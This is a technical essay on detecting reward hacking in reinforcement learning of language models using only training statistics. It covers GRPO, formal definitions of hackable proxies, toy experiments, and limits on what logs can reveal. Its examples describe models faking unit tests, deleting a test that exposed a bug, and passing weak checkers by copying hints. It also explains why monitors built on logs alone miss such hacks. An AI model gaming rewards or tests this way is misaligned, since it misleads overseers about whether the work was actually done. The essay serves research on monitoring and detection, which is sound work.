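# Detecting reward hacking from training statistics without interpretability access

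## What is being detected, and what do training logs contain?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train language models that have already learned from large bodies of text to follow instructions, solve mathematical problems or write working code. The score, a number called the reward, comes from a computer program or from a second model that stands in for human judges. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises through behaviour that does not serve the designers' purpose, or that harms it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a familiar case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

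Every training run produces a log of numbers such as the average reward at each step, the distance the model has moved from its starting point, and the size of each update. Recording the log takes almost no extra compute, and reading it requires no interpretability work, meaning no study of the activations (the intermediate values a model computes between input and output). Whether the log alone is enough to detect reward hacking depends on what has gone wrong and on exactly what the numbers measure.

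### One pass through the training loop

The model in training is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs for any input. In each training step, the policy generates one or more outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. A reward function scores the rollouts, and the trainer converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than a baseline. A gradient step then raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated policy generates the rollouts for the next batch.

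Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from the rollouts themselves. For one prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose eight rollouts answer the same sum and two get it right, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. A correct rollout therefore has a stronger effect on the policy when successes are rare, even though its reward is still 1.

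The trainer does not maximise the advantages directly. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of output $i$ under the current policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. In the form that *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives, GRPO maximises

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

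averaged over prompts. The clip removes any gain from pushing a good output's probability up by more than a factor of $1+\epsilon$ within one round of updates, or a bad one's down below $1-\epsilon$. The last term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

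The clip comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data, which ordinary policy gradients do not tolerate well. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, their method averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.)

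PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a separately learned function that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO has no critic, which saves memory because the critic is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). However, GRPO needs more rollouts per prompt because it calculates an output's advantage entirely by comparing that output with others for the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

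### Three objectives and the two gaps between them

It is easy to speak of "the objective" of a training run as if there were one. There are three.

The intended objective is what the designers want the model to do. The proxy reward is the reward as coded, which stands in for that intention. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts proxies for language models by where the score comes from: a reward model that predicts human preferences, an AI judge, or a checker such as a unit test. Even a checker, which looks the most trustworthy of these, normally tests only the final answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning passes as easily as a proof. The optimised objective is the quantity that the parameter updates actually raise, after normalisation, clipping and penalties have changed the reward.

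The intent-to-reward gap is the difference between what developers intend and what the reward code measures. For a prompt $x$ and output $y$, Wang and colleagues write it as $\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$, the true value minus the proxy reward. The formula should not be taken too literally, because nobody knows the units of $r^{\star}$. The order of outputs matters more than the exact difference, and the proxy fails when it ranks a worse output above a better one.

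The reward-to-update gap is the difference between the reward that the code computes and what the parameter updates optimize, and it arises in several ways in GRPO. When all rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and only the KL term contributes a gradient, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. Prompts that the policy always gets right and prompts that it always gets wrong therefore both contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. The paper's remedy is to keep a buffer of rollouts with nonzero advantage and update only when the buffer is full. This uses compute better, but the data behind each update is then no longer an unfiltered sample of what the policy does. Dividing by the standard deviation and adding a KL penalty also make the updates optimize something other than the reward alone.

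The two gaps need separate treatment because they differ in what an observer can compute. The reward-to-update gap arises entirely inside the training program, which could log the rewards, advantages, clip and penalty. The program doesn't contain the intended objective unless somebody adds it, which is the basis for the claim that logs underdetermine that objective.

### When a proxy can be hacked

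Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, one the true reward and the other the proxy. The pair is hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy improves one score and worsens the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

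Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because the omitted kitchen is not worth more than either rewarded room.

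The safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and earns 0 from the proxy. A robot that cleans the attic half the time is worth 0.5 and earns 0.5, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable pair of reward functions must either order all policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Two linear functions on a region with volume will order some pair of points oppositely unless they increase in the same direction or one of them is constant. The result also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal under one of the rewards, since that set has volume too. Over a finite list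 of policies, by contrast, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

A language model is a stochastic policy, so the theorem is a problem for any simplified reward, though how serious a problem is debatable. The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but training follows one path and may never come near that change. The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward counts against the proxy even if no optimiser would find it. Skalse and colleagues concede both points and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

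Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the definition too restrictive to be useful and start instead from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or the model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. The optimised policy blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380 (the latter a median over five seeds). This definition rules out fewer proxies, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward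 Hacking* (2025), which adopts it, also calls it the less strict of the two.

Neither definition is quite suited to monitoring. Hackability is a property of two reward functions and is fixed before training starts, whereas a monitor has to determine whether a particular run is hacking at a particular step. The comparison with a base policy can be made for a particular run and step, but it misses partial cheating. A coding model that learns to solve many more problems honestly, but also to fake the tests on a tenth of them, may still perform well above its starting point. Detection experiments therefore tend to count hacking behaviour in the rollouts and set a threshold for its onset, which varies between experiments.

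### A run in which the reward reached its maximum

A small experiment illustrates the problem. It used GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with half a billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer inside a pair of tags. The reward checked only for the tags, not whether the answer was correct. Every 20 steps, an evaluation on 50 problems also measured accuracy, taking the last number in each output as the model's answer.

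The reward was format compliance, which rose from 0.438 before training to 0.968 by step 20 and stayed at its maximum of 1.000 from step 60 onwards. Accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060 by step 20, and was 0.025 when training ended at step 100.

The reward curve looks nearly ideal, but the model lost nearly all of its modest ability to do the sums, and more than four fifths of that loss had happened by step 20. The early fall came from the gap between intent and reward, because the code left out correctness. The reward-to-update gap did not cause it, since the optimiser quickly raised the quantity in the code. Later the reward-to-update gap contributes too, because once all eight rollouts in a group carry the tags, their advantages are zero and the reward supplies no gradient, not even back towards correct answers.

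A companion run gave correctness a weight of 0.7 and format a weight of 0.3. Its mean reward rose from 0.381 to 0.570, and its accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 by the same last-number measure. Reward therefore rose in both runs, even though the other run ruined the model.

This is weak evidence for anything general, because each run used one seed and a very small model, and no serious team would train on a format check alone and expect arithmetic to improve. The example is useful because everyone can agree on what went wrong, which is not true of subtler cases.

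### What a standard run logs

A scalar training metric is a single number recorded at each step. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, describes the metrics recorded for PPO and GRPO by TRL, a widely used open-source post-training library. The usual dashboard consists of these metrics plus the loss and gradient norm, which come from ordinary neural-network training.

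| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | $\bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i$ over the $N$ rollouts of a step |
| Reward variance | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$, over the batch or within each group; often logged as its square root |
| KL divergence | $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$, in nats, estimated from the sampled tokens |
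| Entropy | $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the policy's probability for next token $v$, averaged over positions; high when the policy spreads its bets |
| Response length | Mean number of tokens per rollout, often with the share of rollouts cut off at the length limit |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens whose probability ratio ran into the limits $1-\epsilon$ or $1+\epsilon$ |
| Loss | The negative of the objective $J$, plus the critic's prediction error in PPO |
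| Gradient norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$, where $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to parameter $j$ |

Several of these statistics are less informative than their names suggest. For example, if the reward is always 0 or 1, its variance over the batch is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$, which can be computed from the mean $\bar r$. Variance within groups does add information, because it depends on whether successes cluster on a few easy prompts or spread over many.

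In GRPO, advantages within a group sum to zero by construction. At the first update on a fresh batch, every probability ratio is 1, so the reward part of the loss averages to zero and the loss equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The policy still learns because the gradient is not zero. A flat loss curve near zero is therefore normal in both healthy and unhealthy runs, which can mislead people used to supervised learning, where the loss is the main sign of progress.

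"Reward" is ambiguous. TRL's PPO trainer, as von Csefalvay describes it, records the raw score, the KL penalty and their sum under three separate names, and the "reward curve" in a report may show either the raw score or the sum. TRL's GRPO trainer records an overall reward after weighting the components. In the companion run above, the weights and the format figures imply that format accounted for 0.134 of the 0.189 rise in mean reward, or about 70 per cent. The total alone would not reveal this, so the two components need separate curves, which add no overhead.

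Some statistics may also be missing from the logs. TRL's GRPO trainer logs KL divergence only if the penalty weight $\beta$ is above zero, so a run without the penalty has no record of the policy's drift from the reference model unless someone computes it separately.

von Csefalvay also attaches alarm levels to the dashboard, for instance a clip fraction above 30 per cent or a shift in mean response length of more than 30 per cent from the starting model, and reads reward that climbs without limit as a likely sign of reward hacking. These are rules of thumb from practice. A high clip fraction means that the updates were large, which is worth knowing, but large updates towards honest solutions trip the same alarm.

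### Levels of access

How hard detection is depends on how much the observer can see. The levels below run roughly from least to most.

1. The reward curve: mean reward at each step and nothing else.
2. All the scalar training metrics in the table above.
3. Optimiser telemetry: gradient norms layer by layer, the sizes of the updates, and the running averages that the optimiser keeps of past gradients. Whether these add anything is a question for a later section.
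4. Rollout text: what the policy wrote, with the reward each output received.
5. A reference score: a trusted measure of the intended objective that plays no part in training, such as accuracy in the format-only run.
6. Per-example gradients: the update that each rollout would cause on its own, before the trainer averages over the batch.
7. Activations.

The reward curve, scalar metrics and optimiser telemetry clearly require no interpretability access. Neither do KL divergence and entropy, because they are computed from the policy's output probabilities, although someone who sees only text lacks those probabilities.

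Rollout text and reference scores can also be used without interpretability access, but they are a different kind of evidence from training statistics. A person who reads the rollouts of the format-only run and notices that the sums are wrong is adding knowledge of the task that the reward function does not include, and a reference score adds such knowledge automatically. A detector that uses either one does not rely on training statistics alone, and anyone reporting its success should say so. The ranking is loose here too, since a team may well have a held-out accuracy figure without having saved any rollouts.

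Monitoring during training can require interpretability access, just as auditing afterwards can. Wang and colleagues organise detection methods by stage, and they describe monitoring at training time as tracking structure in the model's latent representations, which requires that access.

Per-example gradients are the borderline case. Using them doesn't require interpreting neurons, and the trainer already computes their average at every step. But storing them uncompressed takes one number per parameter for every rollout, or half a billion numbers per rollout for the small Qwen model. They also contain much of the information in activations. In a linear layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a sum, over tokens, of products between the layer's input activations and the error signal backpropagated to its output. A detector built on these gradients therefore uses activations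 indirectly, even if its designers never inspect the model's internals.

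## Can a training log show, even in principle, that the reward has parted from its purpose?

The log of a single run cannot show by itself that the reward has diverged from its purpose. Its numbers depend on the reward code and the path the policy took, and the designers' wishes affect neither once training has begun. To be evidence of hacking, the log must be combined with an assumption about how the proxy reward relates to the intended objective, and that evidence is only as reliable as the assumption.

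### One log, two intended objectives

Two teams could run the same training program with the same starting model, prompts, reward code and random seed. Suppose the first team wants exactly what the code rewards, while the second wants something else, for which the code is a poor proxy.

At the first step the two policies are identical, so they produce the same rollouts. The reward code does not take what each team wants as an input, so it returns the same rewards. The advantages, the gradient and the update depend only on the rollouts, the rewards and the current parameters, so both policies change in the same way and both programs add the same line to the log. Every later step therefore also starts from identical policies, and the teams end up with the same log even though only one of them has a hacked model.

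With different seeds the logs would differ, but every possible log would still be equally probable for both teams. Write $L$ for the log, $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward and $u_1, u_2$ for the two intended objectives. Then $P(L \mid \tilde r, u_1) = P(L \mid \tilde r, u_2)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(u_1 \mid L, \tilde r)}{P(u_2 \mid L, \tilde r)} = \frac{P(u_1 \mid \tilde r)}{P(u_2 \mid \tilde r)}.$$

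Someone who gave the second objective a 10 per cent chance of being the real one before the run should still give it 10 per cent after reading the whole log.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use the induction just given to prove this for training with a pass-or-fail checker that accepts every correct output and perhaps some wrong ones. They let the monitor read the prompts, outputs, checker's verdicts, policy's parameters and probabilities, gradients, and anything computed from these. Whatever the monitor does with this record, its detection rate when hacks exist equals its false-alarm rate when every accepted output is correct. The proof also covers activations, because they are a function of the parameters and the prompt. Looking inside the model therefore helps only if the person looking knows something about the task, or about what cheating looks like, that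 isn't in the reward code.

Even a monitor that knows some hacks exist cannot reliably identify them from the record. Moya and colleagues show that, for any accepted output, there is a way of labelling outputs as correct or wrong that fits all the checker's verdicts and makes the monitor's guess about that output wrong at least half the time. A rule that adjusts training from the record alone also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct outputs.

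They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. A team that cared only about the last two digits would have got the same log and called the run a near-perfect success. The researchers had planted the behaviour by first fine-tuning the model on examples, 30 per cent of which were hacks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

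The argument holds only if the reward code stays fixed or changes independently of the intended objective. If developers read some rollouts halfway through training and patch the tests, the run then depends on what they intended, and the two teams' logs would no longer match.

Some proposed diagnostics look like log statistics but can't be computed from a standard training log. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, defines a "Goodhart Divergence Metric" as the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window. The correlation is reasonable to plot, but it requires the true reward, which a standard log doesn't include.

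### A policy with two actions

A policy that chooses between two actions gives a numerical example of the problem. One action starts with probability 0.02 and earns a proxy reward of 1, while the other earns 0. In the repair world, the rewarded action fixes a bug and is worth 1 to the designers. In the deletion world, it deletes the test that exposed the bug and is worth −1, because the bug is now harder to find. The other action leaves the code alone in both worlds and is worth 0.

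Let $p$ be the current probability of the rewarded action. The mean reward is $p$. The KL divergence from the starting policy and the entropy are

$$D_{\text{KL}} = p \ln\frac{p}{0.02} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.98}, \qquad H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Mean reward $p$ | KL divergence (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Intended score, repair world | Intended score, deletion world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
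| 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.325 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.273 | 0.693 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 3.198 | 0.325 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| 0.99 | 3.817 | 0.056 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

As $p$ approaches 1, the KL divergence approaches $\ln 50$, or 3.91 nats, and the entropy falls towards 0 after its peak of 0.693. The first three columns are the same in both worlds, and so is the gradient, because it depends only on $p$ and the proxy reward. Somebody who treats a late fall in entropy as a symptom of hacking would correctly flag the deletion world but would also flag the repair world, where there is no hacking.

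Only one action ever earns reward in the example above, but a case in Moya and colleagues has three possible outputs: a correct one with probability $p_G$, a hack with probability $p_H$, and one that the checker rejects. The checker accepts the first two, so the mean reward is $p = p_G + p_H$. If training follows the exact gradient and each output has its own adjustable score, the log of the ratio $p_H/p_G$ changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$. Whichever accepted output is more probable at the start therefore becomes even more probable relative to the other.

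The mean reward in this case rises at the rate $(1-p)^2(p_G^2 + p_H^2 + p^2)$, which stays the same if $p_G$ and $p_H$ swap places. A run that starts with a 10 per cent chance of the correct output and a 30 per cent chance of the hack therefore has the same reward curve as a run that starts with those chances swapped, even though the hack takes over in the first run and the correct output takes over in the second.

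Simulations with larger sets of outputs behaved similarly. The reward rose in every case, but the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted outputs were hacks at the start. Correctness rose when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. The log lacks the labels needed to compute this share.

### What one can infer about a reward from data

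A related problem in reward learning is how much of an unknown reward function one can recover from data that depend on it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) model a data source as a function $f$ from reward functions to data. Two reward functions are in the same class if $f$ gives the same data for both, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish between members of a class.

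The range of reward functions that fit the data depends on where the data comes from. If an expert always acts optimally and sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, its behavior shows which actions are optimal in each state, but every reward function with those optimal actions fits equally well. Exact total rewards for whole episodes narrow the range further, leaving undetermined only bonuses that cancel out over an episode and rewards for events that can never occur.

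The exact rewards in a training log provide a lot of information about the proxy reward function that produced them, but the developers already have that function as code. If the proxy is held fixed, the log would be the same whatever the intended objective was, so it can't be used to tell one possible objective from another. Learning from an expert's demonstrations works better because the expert acts on the true reward, so the data depend on it.

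A short proposition in the same paper shows that anything computed from an ambiguous object inherits its ambiguity. If a training log is consistent with several intended objectives, no statistic computed from the log can distinguish between them, and neither can a neural network trained to read logs.

The ambiguity doesn't matter when every member of the class implies the same answer to the question. Predicting how fast the reward will rise over the next hundred steps doesn't require knowing what the designers wanted, but deciding whether the rise is a hack does. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each settles something the other leaves open. Adding the KL curve to the reward curve doesn't help here, since neither depends on the intended objective, but adding even a few human judgements of rollouts can.

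*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates how much judging the text of responses can reveal beyond their proxy reward. It compared 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all chosen for high proxy reward, so the group means were close, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, given only the text, gave the two groups mean scores of 0.78 and 0.34. It could separate them because it has some information about what a good response looks like.

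### One run and many runs

In practice, a detector would learn from many runs, on different tasks and with different reward code, that people have already labelled as hacking or honest. Across these runs, hacks may differ from honest learning on average, for example by being easier to find, quicker to learn or narrower in the outputs they produce. If so, logs of hacking runs will have a different distribution from logs of honest runs, and a detector can learn the difference. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares two purposes behind the same run, with the reward code and the path held fixed.

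Suppose that exploits in a set of coding tasks typically start with probability 0.02 and honest solutions with probability 0.002. With eight rollouts per prompt, about 15 per cent of groups contain at least one exploit, and about 1.6 per cent contain at least one honest solution. The exploit therefore gets useful GRPO updates roughly nine times as often, and an early, steep rise in reward would be a fair warning sign. The same rise would be misleading on a task where the honest solution starts at 0.02. The detector depends on an assumption about which hacks occur and which honest skills they compete with, and that assumption cannot be tested from the new run's log.

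The correlations can also be weak. *EvalStop* (2026), a study of stopping jobs early on shared training platforms, tested a detector that raised an alarm when the training loss stopped improving. It flagged 38.3 per cent of hacking jobs and 24.7 per cent of healthy ones, because the loss flattened at a similar point in both. If 10 per cent of runs hack, an alarm from this detector raises the probability that a run is hacking to only about 15 per cent. A detector that used an outside evaluation score flagged only 1.5 per cent of healthy jobs, and 98.3 per cent of its alarms were correct.

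*SimHack* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It learned the dynamics of reward hacking from a set of reference runs and used them to predict when hacking would begin under other training recipes. The predictions captured how the onset shifted with changes to the model size, the number of rollouts, the learning rate or the order of prompts, made one at a time. This is evidence of regularities within a family of runs. It is less informative about new kinds of exploit, because the tests varied the recipe and the researchers already knew how to measure the form of hacking involved.

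These regularities may not carry over widely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models in a setting where they could cheat. When cheating began, the true reward levelled off in two Qwen models and fell in two others. If even the true reward follows no single pattern when cheating begins, its indirect traces in the log probably don't either.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives models coding tasks with altered tests that no correct solution can pass, found that models cheated more when the original task was easier. It attributes this to an agent's need to understand a codebase even to cheat in it. These results come from evaluations of finished models, not training runs, but they cast doubt on any detector that relies on hacks appearing mainly in hard tasks.

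### Assumptions about how the proxy can be wrong

One can also state an assumption about the proxy and work out what follows, instead of learning a correlation. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show why some such assumption is necessary in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They pair every possible world with a second world in which the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot R$ instead of $\dot R$, and the reward signal is distorted so that the agent observes the same rewards. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the same total, so it cannot do well in both.

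"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields maximum reward. From the rewards alone, the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is the faulty one.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that the designers have made some states safe, for example those in the laboratory, and that at most a known number of the other states give false rewards. They reject a simpler assumption, that the true reward never differs from the observed reward by more than a small amount, because all their examples violate it. A hacked state typically has a high observed reward and little or no true reward. Research on robust decision-making has used such bounds, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, but they mostly rule out reward hacking by assumption.

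*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) limits the direction of the error instead of its size. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In training, it describes cases where the true reward rises at first as the optimiser increases the proxy, then falls.

Their explanation is geometric. A list of numbers $\eta$ describes a policy by recording how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is then a weighted sum, $J_R = \eta \cdot R$, so each reward function is a direction in the space of such lists. The lists that policies can produce form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. The relevant angle is between the proxy and the true reward after projecting both onto the space that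 the solid spans. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in the direction that still raises the proxy. This new direction may point away from the true reward, and then the true reward starts to fall. Each further face forces another turn, which can also make the true reward fall. After each turn, the proxy gains less per unit of distance.

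This last fact gives a stopping rule. If $\theta$ is an upper bound on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward, stop at the first step $i$ where

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, and its maximum is $\lVert M R_1\rVert$, the length of the projected proxy. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the next step and the proxy, so that the gain per unit of distance is $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum. A true reward at angle $\theta$ from the proxy can be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ away from the step. In that worst case, the true reward falls if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$.

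The stopping rule needs a bound to set its threshold. With a bound of 30 degrees, training stops when the gain drops below half its maximum. With 60 degrees, it stops when the gain drops below 87 per cent of its maximum, and with 90 degrees, it stops as soon as the path departs at all from the proxy's direction.

In the two-action example the solid is just a line, so the angle between proxy and true reward can only be 0 degrees, in the repair world, or 180 degrees, in the deletion world. Any bound below 180 degrees excludes the deletion world before training starts. The assumption settles the matter there, and the log contributes nothing. (The line is a special case in another way. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee of unhackable pairs for finite lists of policies can fail there, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the policies' visit counts not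 all lie on one line.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random decision problems with up to 512 states. They drew random pairs of reward functions and blended them to get proxies at a range of distances from the true reward. Over 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle bound might fall, but in most cases the actual true reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

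In these experiments, the researchers gave the rule the correct angle, which they could compute because they had chosen both rewards. In an ordinary run, someone has to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without any rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which amounts to collecting a reference score.

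The distance in the formula is a second obstacle for language models. It measures changes in how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a language model, a state is all the text so far, so computing the distance would require a frequency for every possible text paired with every possible next token. Most logs include KL divergence, but the proof doesn't apply to that measure.

### A known ceiling on honest performance

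Under a simpler assumption, that honest work can pass at most a share $c$ of the tasks, the reward curve alone can reveal hacking. If the pass rate $r$ rises above $c$, at least $r - c$ of the rollouts must be passing some other way. If 5 per cent of the answer keys in a problem set are wrong, $c$ is close to 0.95, and a reward of 1.00 should worry the team. In the two-action example with $c = 0.6$, a mean reward of 0.9 would imply that at least 30 per cent of rollouts are hacks. A reward below $c$ doesn't show whether the policy is hacking, because it could hack half the tasks and fail the rest.

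The ceiling is most useful when it is zero, because every pass is then a hack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies models trained in environments that reward misbehaviour, measures hacking this way with tasks from ImpossibleBench. In one set of tasks the tests expect a single wrong value, and in the other an added test contradicts an existing one. Even though the tasks were built for this purpose, the researchers had to remove 54 of 348 software-engineering tasks from the first set and 66 of 348 from the second because the altered test files were broken. Some did not compile, for example. A broken test file may reject hacks along with honest work, which makes a policy appear to hack less than it does.

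A ceiling is harder to establish for tasks that nobody designed to be impossible. *SpecGuard* (2026) tries to prove that a task's tests conflict with its description before an agent attempts it. On 349 software tasks with known conflicts, its verdict was wrong for 27.4 per cent of those that depended on stored data or the state of the repository. For tasks that required heavy computation, it was rarely wrong but reached no conclusion on 68.9 per cent of them.

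A task that no model has yet solved honestly may still be solvable, so a monitor should not automatically set its ceiling at zero. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 such tasks from a benchmark of command-line work. After review, 78 remained as candidates for sound but unsolved tasks, and the other 47 needed repair, exclusion or further investigation. For 85 of the 125, a reference solution had passed the tests at least once, so their ceiling was above zero. If a stronger model began to pass those tasks during training, a monitor with the ceiling at zero would report honest progress as hacking.

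## Does distance from the starting model reveal reward hacking?

A reward model is trained mostly on outputs that the starting model is likely to produce. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in that training data, where the reward model's scores are less reliable. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason a proxy can track quality early in training and fail later. The KL divergence from the starting model, which many logs already contain, is therefore a possible warning sign. However, the divergence at which a proxy fails varies between rewards, and some hacks require very little divergence.

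### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. The large model's score, called the gold score, was the reference.

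They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

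where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test of prediction: Gao and his co-authors chose it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then held up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The other formula has infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training.

Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop, $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The second expression is very sensitive to the coefficients. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, but raising $\beta$ to 0.5 moves the peak to 7.4 nats.

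A monitor with access only to the proxy score cannot fit these coefficients, because they describe the gold score. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, roughly in proportion to $d$, and Gao and his co-authors could not find a satisfactory formula for it. Even a perfect formula for the proxy score would not give the gold score, because the training log does not depend on the gold score. A team could measure gold curves for several of its own reward models and interpolate, since the coefficients vary smoothly with proxy size, but it would need a reference score to calibrate against.

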